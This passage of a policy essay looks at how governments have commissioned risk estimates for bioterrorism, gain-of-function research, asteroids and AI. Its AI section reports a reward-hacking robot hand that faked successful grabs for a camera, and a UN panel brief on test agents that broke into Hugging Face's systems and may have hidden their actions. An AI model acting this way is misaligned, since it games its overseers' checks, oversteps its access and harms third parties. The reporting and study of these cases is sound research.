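In a model with fixed attack probabilities, guarding A appears to save 720 lives. But an attacker who sees the guards will move to B, so the real saving is 200 and the model overstates the benefit by a factor of 3.6. Relying on the model would also lead to the wrong defence, because guarding both targets lightly would save 500 lives against an attacker who adapts.

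Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the committee, also made a less convincing argument. They wrote that before September 2001, experts would have given a very small probability to an attack on the World Trade Center using aircraft, and that multiplying it by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. But any attack looks unlikely when an analyst describes it in enough detail. An event tree can address this by adding up the risks of all the possible attacks.

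The committee's other complaints included mathematical errors, a disease model that needed data nobody had, and the fact that DHS had published only relative scores. David Banks, a statistician on the committee, explained in a talk hosted by NISS, an American statistics institute, that the software divided every risk by the largest one. An agent with a score of 0.5 was half as dangerous as the worst agent, but the scores did not show whether the worst agent was likely to kill ten people or ten thousand, which someone deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know.

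The committee advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected it.

### Three models of an adversary

The committee suggested three replacements. All of them start with what the attacker wants and work out what the attacker will do.

The simplest model is a decision tree. It keeps chance events, such as whether a stolen sample survives, as probabilities, but wherever the terrorist has a choice, it selects the option with the highest expected damage. DHS could have built this model quickly because it reused much of the existing event tree and ran on commercial software.

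The second model has three stages. The government first chooses its defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the harm with whatever it has already bought. In symbols, the government solves

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)],

where d is the defence, a the attack and m the response. The last column of the table above gives the first two stages for three possible defences, and the best defence is the one with the smallest number. A real calculation would also include a budget for each side, since terrorists cannot develop every weapon and governments cannot afford every defence.

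The third model uses game theory, which studies choices that depend on what other people choose, and lets the consequences vary at random. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* acknowledges that nobody yet knew how long the model would take to run on a problem of realistic size, and that the model could not yet compare whole packages of defences. The committee thought no single model would be enough. It also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists, which are a cheap way to find overlooked weaknesses but do not show how to divide a budget.

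DHS received the draft report for a security check and also rebutted its substance. In DHS (2008), officials argued that the new models assume a terrorist who always knows which choice will do the most harm. Even the government could not always predict that, they said, after a decade of work on sophisticated simulations. A realistic model would need to use the harm that terrorists expect to cause, and nobody had data on that. In the example, an attacker who wrongly believed that A was still the better target would attack it and kill 100 people, so guarding A would save far more lives than the worst case suggests.

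DHS also said in its rebuttal that intelligence analysts had already allowed for terrorists' aims and cunning in their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007. DHS added that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of its rankings, and that only one of the supposed mathematical errors was real and it had not affected the results. It pointed out that the committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting the decision-tree model at conferences as the best solution. Reviewers who favour a particular method are not fully disinterested, even if they have no stake in the work they are reviewing.

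I think the committee was right on the main point, though DHS had a good objection to worst-case models. An expert can allow for a terrorist's cunning, but only against the defences the expert has in mind. To decide whether a new defence is worth buying, officials need to know how attackers would respond to it, and they cannot learn that from a fixed set of probabilities. The purpose of the assessment was to compare defences. The experts' probabilities were more defensible for ranking the threats that existed in 2006.

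Predicting an adaptive attacker is hard even for an analyst who accepts all this. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which former committee member Gerald Brown wrote with Cox, considers an attacker who does some research before choosing between two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can either protect against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or protect against both, cutting the toll to 200,000 for each.

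If the attacker can learn nothing more, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
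- defending against both: (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

Which defence is better depends on what the attacker will be able to learn, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing a defence that does reasonably well across the range of plausible attack probabilities. They also show that publishing a ranking of threats can make the ranking wrong, since an attacker who reads it may avoid the attacks at the top.

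DHS said publicly that it would adopt all the "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, and it budgeted for research on decision models. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 edition would not have changed their verdict. Researchers have since developed adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory and risk analysis. As *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains, it drops game theory's usual assumption that each side knows what the other knows. The analyst must still estimate how likely the attacker is to take each action.

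### Gain-of-function research and relative risk

Some experiments raise both problems, because an altered pathogen might escape by accident or someone might misuse it. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how a natural strain might evolve. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this work on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to recommend a policy.

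The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds such research, paid for a risk and benefit analysis to inform the board. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the $1.1 million contract went to Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland. The board advised on the design, and NIH supervised the study. The board then had to judge the results, so its review was not wholly independent.

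Gryphon estimated the risk of accidents numerically, and assessed deliberate misuse partly numerically and the benefits separately. Casagrande (2016) told the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the aim was to find how risk changes when a laboratory works on an altered pathogen instead of a natural one.

This approach avoids having to estimate the most uncertain number, the chance that a pathogen escapes. If an altered strain is no more likely to escape than a natural one, that chance cancels out of the comparison, and only the difference in spread remains. This was sensible because earlier estimates of the absolute danger from influenza experiments had disagreed widely.

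But a ratio cannot show whether an experiment is worth its risk. Suppose altering a strain makes a pandemic ten times more likely, and a pandemic would kill a million people.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic from the natural strain | Yearly chance from the altered strain | Expected deaths per year from the altered strain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

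The relative risk is ten in both rows, but even a modest scientific benefit might justify the experiment in the first row, while almost nothing would in the second. DHS's scores for disease agents had the same limitation.

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that critics had less than a month to read a thousand pages before the board met. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) therefore covers only the chapter on accidents. Gryphon's own staff were unhappy with the evidence available. Ritterson and Casagrande called for basic research on laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* (2017). Better data on accidents would have helped the NBAF analysts too.

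The board's working group used the analysis in its May 2016 draft report (NSABB, 2016). The board concluded that gain-of-function experiments differ greatly in risk, and that only a small subset needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a policy along these lines, and NIH lifted the pause. Under the policy, experts from across the government would review proposals likely to produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and weigh the risks and benefits of each. The policy set no numerical limit on risk. Gryphon's comparison suited this approach because it helped to identify which experiments deserved a closer look.

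### From case-by-case review to bans

The COVID-19 pandemic made the argument much more heated, because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. In 2025 President Trump ordered NIH and other agencies to pause or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research. They suspended 40 projects, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy that followed.

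The White House issued that policy in the summer of 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. The ban appears to cover all pathogens, not only those that could cause a pandemic. The policy also bans funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. An independent board will take over review from the funding agencies. Scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years.

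A ban spares officials from having to estimate the risk of each experiment, but someone still has to decide which experiments it covers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage infectious-disease research in general. Other specialists warned that the limits could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks, as reported by Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

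The tuberculosis projects show why the boundary matters. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a comparison like Gryphon's might well have put many of those projects outside the small group that needed special control. The policy gave agencies 120 days to publish detailed guidance and kept the suspended projects on hold in the meantime. It applies only to federal money, and the administration would need a new law from Congress to regulate privately funded research.

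## Why did asteroid estimates lead to steady government action?

Asteroid impacts are one of six hazards in a 2024 US government assessment. They are easier to model than laboratory accidents or terrorist attacks because they don't depend on human error or cunning. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and measured its orbit, they can usually predict its path for decades. The US government has supported searches for asteroids since the 1990s, although it has often funded them late.

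### From craters to expected deaths

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) sets out the full method. For each size of asteroid, analysts multiply the number of asteroids by the chance that a given one hits the Earth in a year and by the number of deaths an impact would cause.

Astronomers estimate the number of asteroids from craters and telescope surveys. The Moon is a better record of past impacts than the Earth, where erosion has erased most craters. Telescopes find today's asteroids but miss many small, dark ones. One way to estimate how many are missing is to check how many of the asteroids in a new survey were already known. If a survey detects 100 asteroids of a certain size in a year and 80 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete for that size.

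The NASA team used orbits to estimate the rate of impact. It concentrated on the fifth of near-Earth objects whose orbits pass within 7.5 million kilometres of the Earth's, and estimated that each has about an 8 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth per year.

The team estimated deaths using separate models of blast on land, tsunamis and worldwide climate damage. The blast model was fairly reliable because of research on nuclear weapons, but nobody had comparable evidence for the other two.

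The simplest calculation dates from the early 1990s, when scientists thought that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happened about once in a million years and could kill a billion people:

1/1,000,000 per year × 1,000,000,000 deaths = 1,000 expected deaths per year

The 2003 team repeated this for 26 size ranges, four of which show how the result depends on size. The first two rows give deaths from blast, and the last two give deaths from damage to the climate.

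| Typical diameter | Estimated number of hazardous objects | Impacts per million years | Average deaths per impact | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 74,000 | 620 | 11,000 | 7 |
| 160 metres | 8,400 | 70 | 58,000 | 4 |
| 1.6 kilometres | 36 | 0.3 | 600 million | 180 |
| 5 kilometres | 2.4 | 0.02 | 3.6 billion | 73 |

Large asteroids account for most of the estimated deaths even though they are rare. The total is very uncertain because nobody knows how big an impact must be to disrupt the climate. The team's central estimate was about 1,000 deaths a year from climate damage, with a range from 320 to 3,100.

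### Spaceguard

In 1990 a committee of the House of Representatives directed NASA to study how to find asteroids faster. The committee accepted that a large impact was extremely unlikely but thought the possible consequences justified preparing for one. NASA convened 24 specialists from four continents, and their report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992), proposed a network of telescopes in both hemispheres that would raise the discovery rate from a few asteroids a month to as many as a thousand. NASA expected this to cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years.

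The report did not produce a programme straight away. Morrison told a House committee in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that ten years earlier there had been very little support outside that committee. In 1994 Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025) dates formal planetary defence efforts from that event. NASA began its part of Spaceguard in 1998, aiming to find more than 90% of near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre by the end of 2008, according to Space Daily's *NASA Releases Near-Earth Object Search Report* (2003). The workshop's plan was ready when politicians became interested, but the Jupiter collision may have done more to interest them than the estimate of deaths did.

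### Was a bigger search worth the money?

By 2002 astronomers had found more than 600 of an estimated 1,000 large asteroids, and NASA chartered a team of 12 scientists, led by Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to consider what to do about smaller ones. The team included the heads of two asteroid surveys and the manager of NASA's own asteroid programme, so some of them stood to gain from a larger search.

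The team estimated that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2008 would pose a hazard of about 300 casualties a year: 51 from blast, 156 from tsunamis and 88 from climate damage. The tsunami figure counts everyone living where the water would reach. The team thought that perhaps a tenth of them would die, which reduces the total to about 155 expected deaths a year.

The team recommended finding 90% of the hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, to remove 90% of the hazard from asteroids smaller than a kilometre. This would take 7 to 20 years and cost between $236 million and $397 million. The team valued each death avoided at $1.6 million, by scaling an American figure of about $7 million down to average world income. At that value, preventing 90% of 155 deaths a year is worth about $220 million annually, so a finished catalogue would repay its cost within two years.

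Even with the team's lowest estimates of the hazard and of the value of a life, the search would bring benefits of about $16 million a year, and the catalogue would pay for itself in 14 to 24 years. Counting damage to property would shorten this period, and giving less value to benefits in the distant future, as economists do, would lengthen it.

One of the team's inputs appears to have been badly wrong. The team used a single formula for the number of asteroids of every size, and it implies about 96,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a more recent population model, puts the number at about 20,000. The formula therefore made impacts by asteroids of around that size look four or five times too frequent. One estimate based on lunar craters had suggested fewer small asteroids, but the team preferred a formula that fitted the sky surveys. Astronomers have since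 corrected the number through more observation, but it is much harder to correct an estimate of how often laboratory staff will make mistakes.

### A law without new money

NASA called the team's findings preliminary, according to Universe Today's *NASA Proposes to Search for Smaller Asteroids*. Congress nonetheless adopted the team's target in 2005 and directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

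The National Research Council then examined the programme. Its *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not requested, and Congress had not provided, any new funds to meet the 2005 goal. The existing surveys could not reach that goal. The council's final report, which also covered ways of deflecting an asteroid, followed in 2010, ten years before the deadline.

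NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) shows how differently the two searches have gone.

| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 kilometre | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| More than 140 metres | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

The share of asteroids wider than 140 metres that astronomers have found depends on the assumed total. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that there are only 20,000, which would mean astronomers have found 57% of them. In February 2026, NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that NASA had located about 40% of roughly 25,000, according to The Washington Times (2026).

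NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor to find most of the rest. Ground-based telescopes detect reflected sunlight, so they have trouble spotting asteroids that are as dark as charcoal or appear close to the Sun in the sky. NEO Surveyor will detect the heat asteroids give off, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026).

A tight budget delayed NEO Surveyor's launch from 2026 to 2028. Lori Glaze, then head of NASA's planetary science division, said that an extra $50 million from Congress would help but would not restore the original date, according to *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*. Space.com reported in *NASA green-lights asteroid-hunting space telescope for 2028 launch* that NASA committed to a cost of $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028 when it confirmed the project. That cost is about three times that of the most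 expensive search the 2003 team recommended, before adjusting for inflation.

The work has since gone faster than planned, and NASA now expects to launch in September 2027 at the earliest. NASA's *Planetary Defense News* reported in October 2026 that engineers had fitted the solar arrays to the spacecraft's sunshade. Even if the launch goes well, the telescope will start work at least seven years after Congress's target date for finishing the search.

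### Can anyone move an asteroid?

The 2003 study assumed that if astronomers found a dangerous asteroid decades in advance, somebody would be able to deflect it, although nobody had yet tried. Without deflection, a catalogue of asteroids could help people evacuate in time but could not save their homes, and it would be of little use against an impact that damaged the global climate.

NASA tested the assumption in 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). It crashed a spacecraft at 14,000 miles an hour into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and changed the moon's course. Scientists later found that the collision had also changed Didymos's path around the Sun.

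DART showed that a spacecraft can move a small asteroid, which strengthens the case for the search. But it did not provide a defence that anyone could use at short notice, and Fast warned in February 2026 that no deflection system was ready.

### The 3% asteroid

In late 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Early observations suggested it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

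The probability of impact reached 3.1% by 18 February and fell to 0.36% by 21 February. Further observations soon ruled out any significant risk to the Earth in the next century.

The estimate rose and then fell because better observations narrowed the range of places where the asteroid might be on a given date, not because astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose the range is at first a line 1.3 million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, lies on it. The chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. When the line shrinks to 100,000 kilometres, the chance is 13% if the Earth is still on it and zero if the Earth is off the end.

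If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids whose estimated impact probability reaches 3% will miss Earth, so a probability that climbs for weeks and then collapses is normal. Officials lose time to prepare if they wait for the number to settle, but they will raise many false alarms if they treat every rise as a trend.

A 3% chance could still justify preparations. On the 2003 study's figures, an asteroid of this size would kill 11,000 people on average if it struck at a random place, so a 3.1% chance amounts to about 340 expected deaths. But about three-quarters of such impacts would kill ten people or fewer, because they would happen over the sea or empty land, while about one in eight would kill more than 10,000. Astronomers can also work out which parts of the world an asteroid might hit, which can make the expected toll much higher or lower.

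After astronomers ruled out an impact with Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid twice in February 2026, and NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact. The agency explained that its knowledge of the orbit had improved and that the orbit itself had not shifted. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 ± 800 kilometres from the Moon's centre.

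In late September 2026, more than six months after the Webb observations had made the 4.3% estimate out of date, a Bangladeshi news site still gave it as current in *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026).

### Why the large asteroids came first

Governments could act on the asteroid hazard more easily partly because astronomers can count asteroids and anyone with a good enough telescope can check an orbit. Critics of the reactor studies had no similar way to test an estimated meltdown rate.

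Searching also reduces the uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty about impacts in the next century comes from not having found every asteroid, since each undiscovered one is already either on course to hit the Earth or not. Each discovery replaces a small statistical risk with a prediction about a particular object. Spaceflight Now's *Perspective on asteroid threat evolving* reports that one participant at a 2002 workshop called impacts "the only major natural hazard" that people could in principle predict and even eliminate. Funding the search therefore improves safety as well as knowledge, provided that deflection works.

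The programme had no obvious opponents either. Nobody loses a livelihood when NASA looks for asteroids, whereas reactor rules cost utilities money and lockdowns close businesses. The astronomers who proposed the search also benefited from it. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that members of both parties supported planetary defence at a House hearing in May 2025, though some worried about proposed cuts to NASA's science budget.

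These advantages apply equally to large and small asteroids, so they cannot explain why astronomers have found 95% of the large ones but only about half of the smaller ones. Cost explains more of the difference. In the early 2000s NASA spent only about $3.5 million a year on the search for large asteroids, much of which used existing telescopes. The search for smaller ones needed hundreds of millions of dollars for new equipment, and that money took many years to arrive despite a favourable cost-benefit study and an act of Congress. The stakes were also lower, because a 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation.

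## What have governments commissioned on AI risk so far?

The 2024 US assessment that covers asteroids also covers AI. It gives a rate for each size of asteroid impact but no likelihood of its own for AI. Since 2022 governments have also paid for a long series of interviews, two ongoing reviews of the evidence, a European programme to build risk models and a British check on methods. None of the work published so far is a full risk model like the one Rasmussen's team built for reactors.

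### A law that asked for numbers

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence act. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government. It also requires a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. The text is in the U.S. Code under *Title 6—Domestic Security*.

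Congress wanted experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It also wanted estimates for each of the main threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition it did not attach to the total. The act refers to "emerging technologies" without naming AI, and the analysts chose to concentrate on AI and synthetic biology.

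DHS gave the work to RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for the department. RAND searched for unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised them in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It built no models and held no expert elicitation. Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the draft. DHS published the report around the end of October 2024, judging by the date in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), about ten months after the legal deadline.

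| Hazard | Likelihood given | Evidence, as RAND judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term forecasts, weaker for later decades |
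| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates, from negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and attacks |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about each hazard, rather than making probabilities their main product: how it might unfold, what it would damage, how good the evidence was and what people could do about it. For some hazards the evidence was so thin that they would have had low confidence in an estimate from any source, and they expected formal expert elicitation to fall short too. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They counted damage to ecosystems, social stability and human capabilities as well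 as deaths, so an event that killed few people but stopped governments from functioning could still be a catastrophe.

On Willis and colleagues' own figures, almost all of the 30-year total would come from the hazards with the weakest evidence, which is partly why it is difficult to estimate. At the rates in the table, the chance of a supervolcano eruption in 30 years is about 0.2%, and the chance of a large asteroid impact is about 0.0003%. For large-scale nuclear war, they quote Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. They also quote a panel of specialists who put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and a group of skilled forecasters who put it at 0.83%. The total would therefore depend mostly on whose opinion the analyst used.

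That is a good reason not to publish one total, but RAND could still have put the same questions to a panel and printed the answers separately. This would at least have shown Congress how much the experts disagreed. Under current law, the next report is not due until December 2033.

### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other disasters worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own. It can contribute to a catastrophe if people use it to cause one, for example by getting help with a weapon, or if a system that people rely on pursues something other than what they want.

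They illustrated the second danger with an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A person watching through a camera rewarded the hand for each success. The hand learned to earn the reward by hovering between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. The stakes would be much higher in a military system. An AI tool that advises nuclear commanders might wrongly report an incoming attack, and a leader might order retaliation.

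The only probabilities in the AI chapter come from other people's surveys. The median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5% in 2016 and again in 2022. A similar survey in 2019 found 2%. Willis and colleagues treated these answers as a guide to what researchers believe, not as estimates of the risk.

They were much more definite about whether AI systems might take control from humans. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, and called accounts of how it might lead to catastrophe "thought exercises". In support, they cited an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models really gain abilities suddenly, neither of which is about a takeover.

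This fits badly with their refusal to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability estimate, it is also too weak to support much reassurance, and many readers will take "no compelling evidence" to mean the probability is low. They warn against this mistake in a footnote elsewhere in the assessment, which says that low confidence is not the same as low probability.

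The assessment also nearly reverses the standard meanings of aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Willis and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as the kind that research can in principle resolve, and epistemic uncertainty as concerning things that nobody can know. By the standard definitions, most of the uncertainty about AI is epistemic, so research could reduce it. This strengthens the assessment's recommendation that the government fund more research on catastrophic risks.

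Finally, Willis and colleagues marked recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because they thought the ways it might happen were too uncertain. Yet the act requires recovery plans that do not depend on the cause. Under the U.S. Code, DHS must add an annex to each federal emergency plan on meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Its planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely out of action and that the armed forces can give little help. Those assumptions would fit a severe AI-enabled attack on power and communications as well as they fit a supervolcanic eruption.

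FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the act sets no deadline for the annex, so a delay there postpones both later deadlines. It is unclear how far either agency has got. FEMA's future has also been in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) notes that on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form.

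Pielke, a policy researcher who mostly discussed the climate chapter, called the assessment "well done" and an excellent starting point. It is a fair introduction to the six hazards. For AI, though, it listed ways things might go wrong without giving the government a way to tell which risks deserved the most money.

### Two hundred conversations

The State Department had commissioned a more alarming report. In autumn 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, it hired Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded the year before to write reports and brief officials on AI safety. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November, while VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* puts the start of the work in October. The firm spoke to more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national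 security officials from several countries.

Gladstone released the resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 11 March 2024. It warned that advanced AI was creating new kinds of risk comparable to those from weapons of mass destruction, and blamed "an acute competitive dynamic" among the leading AI companies (quoted in Claims Journal, 2024). According to WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*, Gladstone feared that foreign actors would steal and weaponise American systems, and that companies would lose control of their own. Gladstone did not think the industry could regulate itself adequately, and proposed five "lines of effort" for the government.

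Interviews are a good way to collect scenarios of what can happen, the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, especially when the people who know most work inside private companies. Unless the interviewer follows a formal procedure like the one in the 1990 study of five reactors, they are a poor way to estimate how likely each scenario is, which is the second question. Asking people in AI what worries them does not produce probabilities that can be averaged, and those who agree to talk about the dangers may be more worried than their colleagues.

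The report carries a notice that its contents are the responsibility of Harris and colleagues and do not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* put the report's cost at $250,000 and described a social media argument about it. It also revealed that Mark Beall, one of the three co-authors, had recently left Gladstone to run a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited funds. The super PAC planned a voter campaign on AI policy and launched on the same day as the report. Beall's move made it easier for opponents to dismiss the findings as advocacy, though it does not make them wrong.

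Two departments of the same government received reports on AI within eight months of each other. One report described loss of control as a threat to national security, and the other described it as a thought exercise. Neither report is a risk model, so it is hard to trace their disagreement to a particular step or number, although readers could do so with the rival estimates for influenza experiments.

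### Reviewing the evidence

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems, hosts the report's secretariat.

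Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs the report by ministerial appointment. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to pay £720,000 to Mila, the Montreal institute he built up, to hire the writers and other staff for the second edition. According to the contract notice, *International Resource* (2025), DSIT did not invite competing bids because it wanted the writers to be accountable to the chair, and only a contract with his own institute would achieve that.

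This arrangement gives Bengio a great deal of control. He sets the report's final scope, chooses the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, reviews the text and then promotes the report to policymakers and the press. He also convenes an expert advisory panel, so others do see the work. But Britain's own guidance for government analysis requires whoever checks a piece of work to be independent of whoever produces it, and here the two roles overlap.

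In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Because he also leads the International AI Safety Report, agreement between the panel and the report is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings.

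The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI, including nuclear command, even though RAND's analysts saw nuclear command as one of the main ways AI could add to an existing danger.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covered seven areas, from economics to child safety. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The report was ready for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva that month, and the next report is due for a second dialogue in May 2027.

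In September the panel published a brief on loss of control, which it defined as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) reports that three conditions researchers had long warned about occurred together in a real system: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

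The panel's first explanation was ordinary carelessness about cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions. The incident is the kind of evidence RAND's analysts had found missing two years earlier. But it is only one incident, which people stopped, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will remain controllable.

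In reviews like these, experts collect research findings and judge how far to trust them. A risk modeller also has to account for every step between a hazard and a harm, including steps that nobody has studied. Suppose tests find that an AI system makes an amateur three times as likely to succeed in producing a dangerous pathogen. A reviewer can report that result and comment on the quality of the tests. A modeller also has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed without help, and how many people would die.

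| Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | Successes per year without AI | Successes per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

The test result is the same in both rows, but the added danger is 10,000 times greater in the second. A careful reviewer will report only "three times as likely", because that is all the tests support. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the system needs some idea of which row is closer to the truth, and will have to guess if nobody has made an explicit estimate.

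### Contracts for risk models

The European Commission has gone furthest towards buying such estimates. Its AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and in 2025 it offered €9.08 million for outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from a group that campaigns on AI risk, describes six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk:

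- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society.

Contractors for these lots are to hold workshops on risk modelling, develop tests, write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and watch for new dangers. The sixth lot funds software to run the tests.

The weapons lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in threats and testing. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, February 2026) sets out three years of work. The consortium will run workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, which will guide its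 tests of leading AI models.

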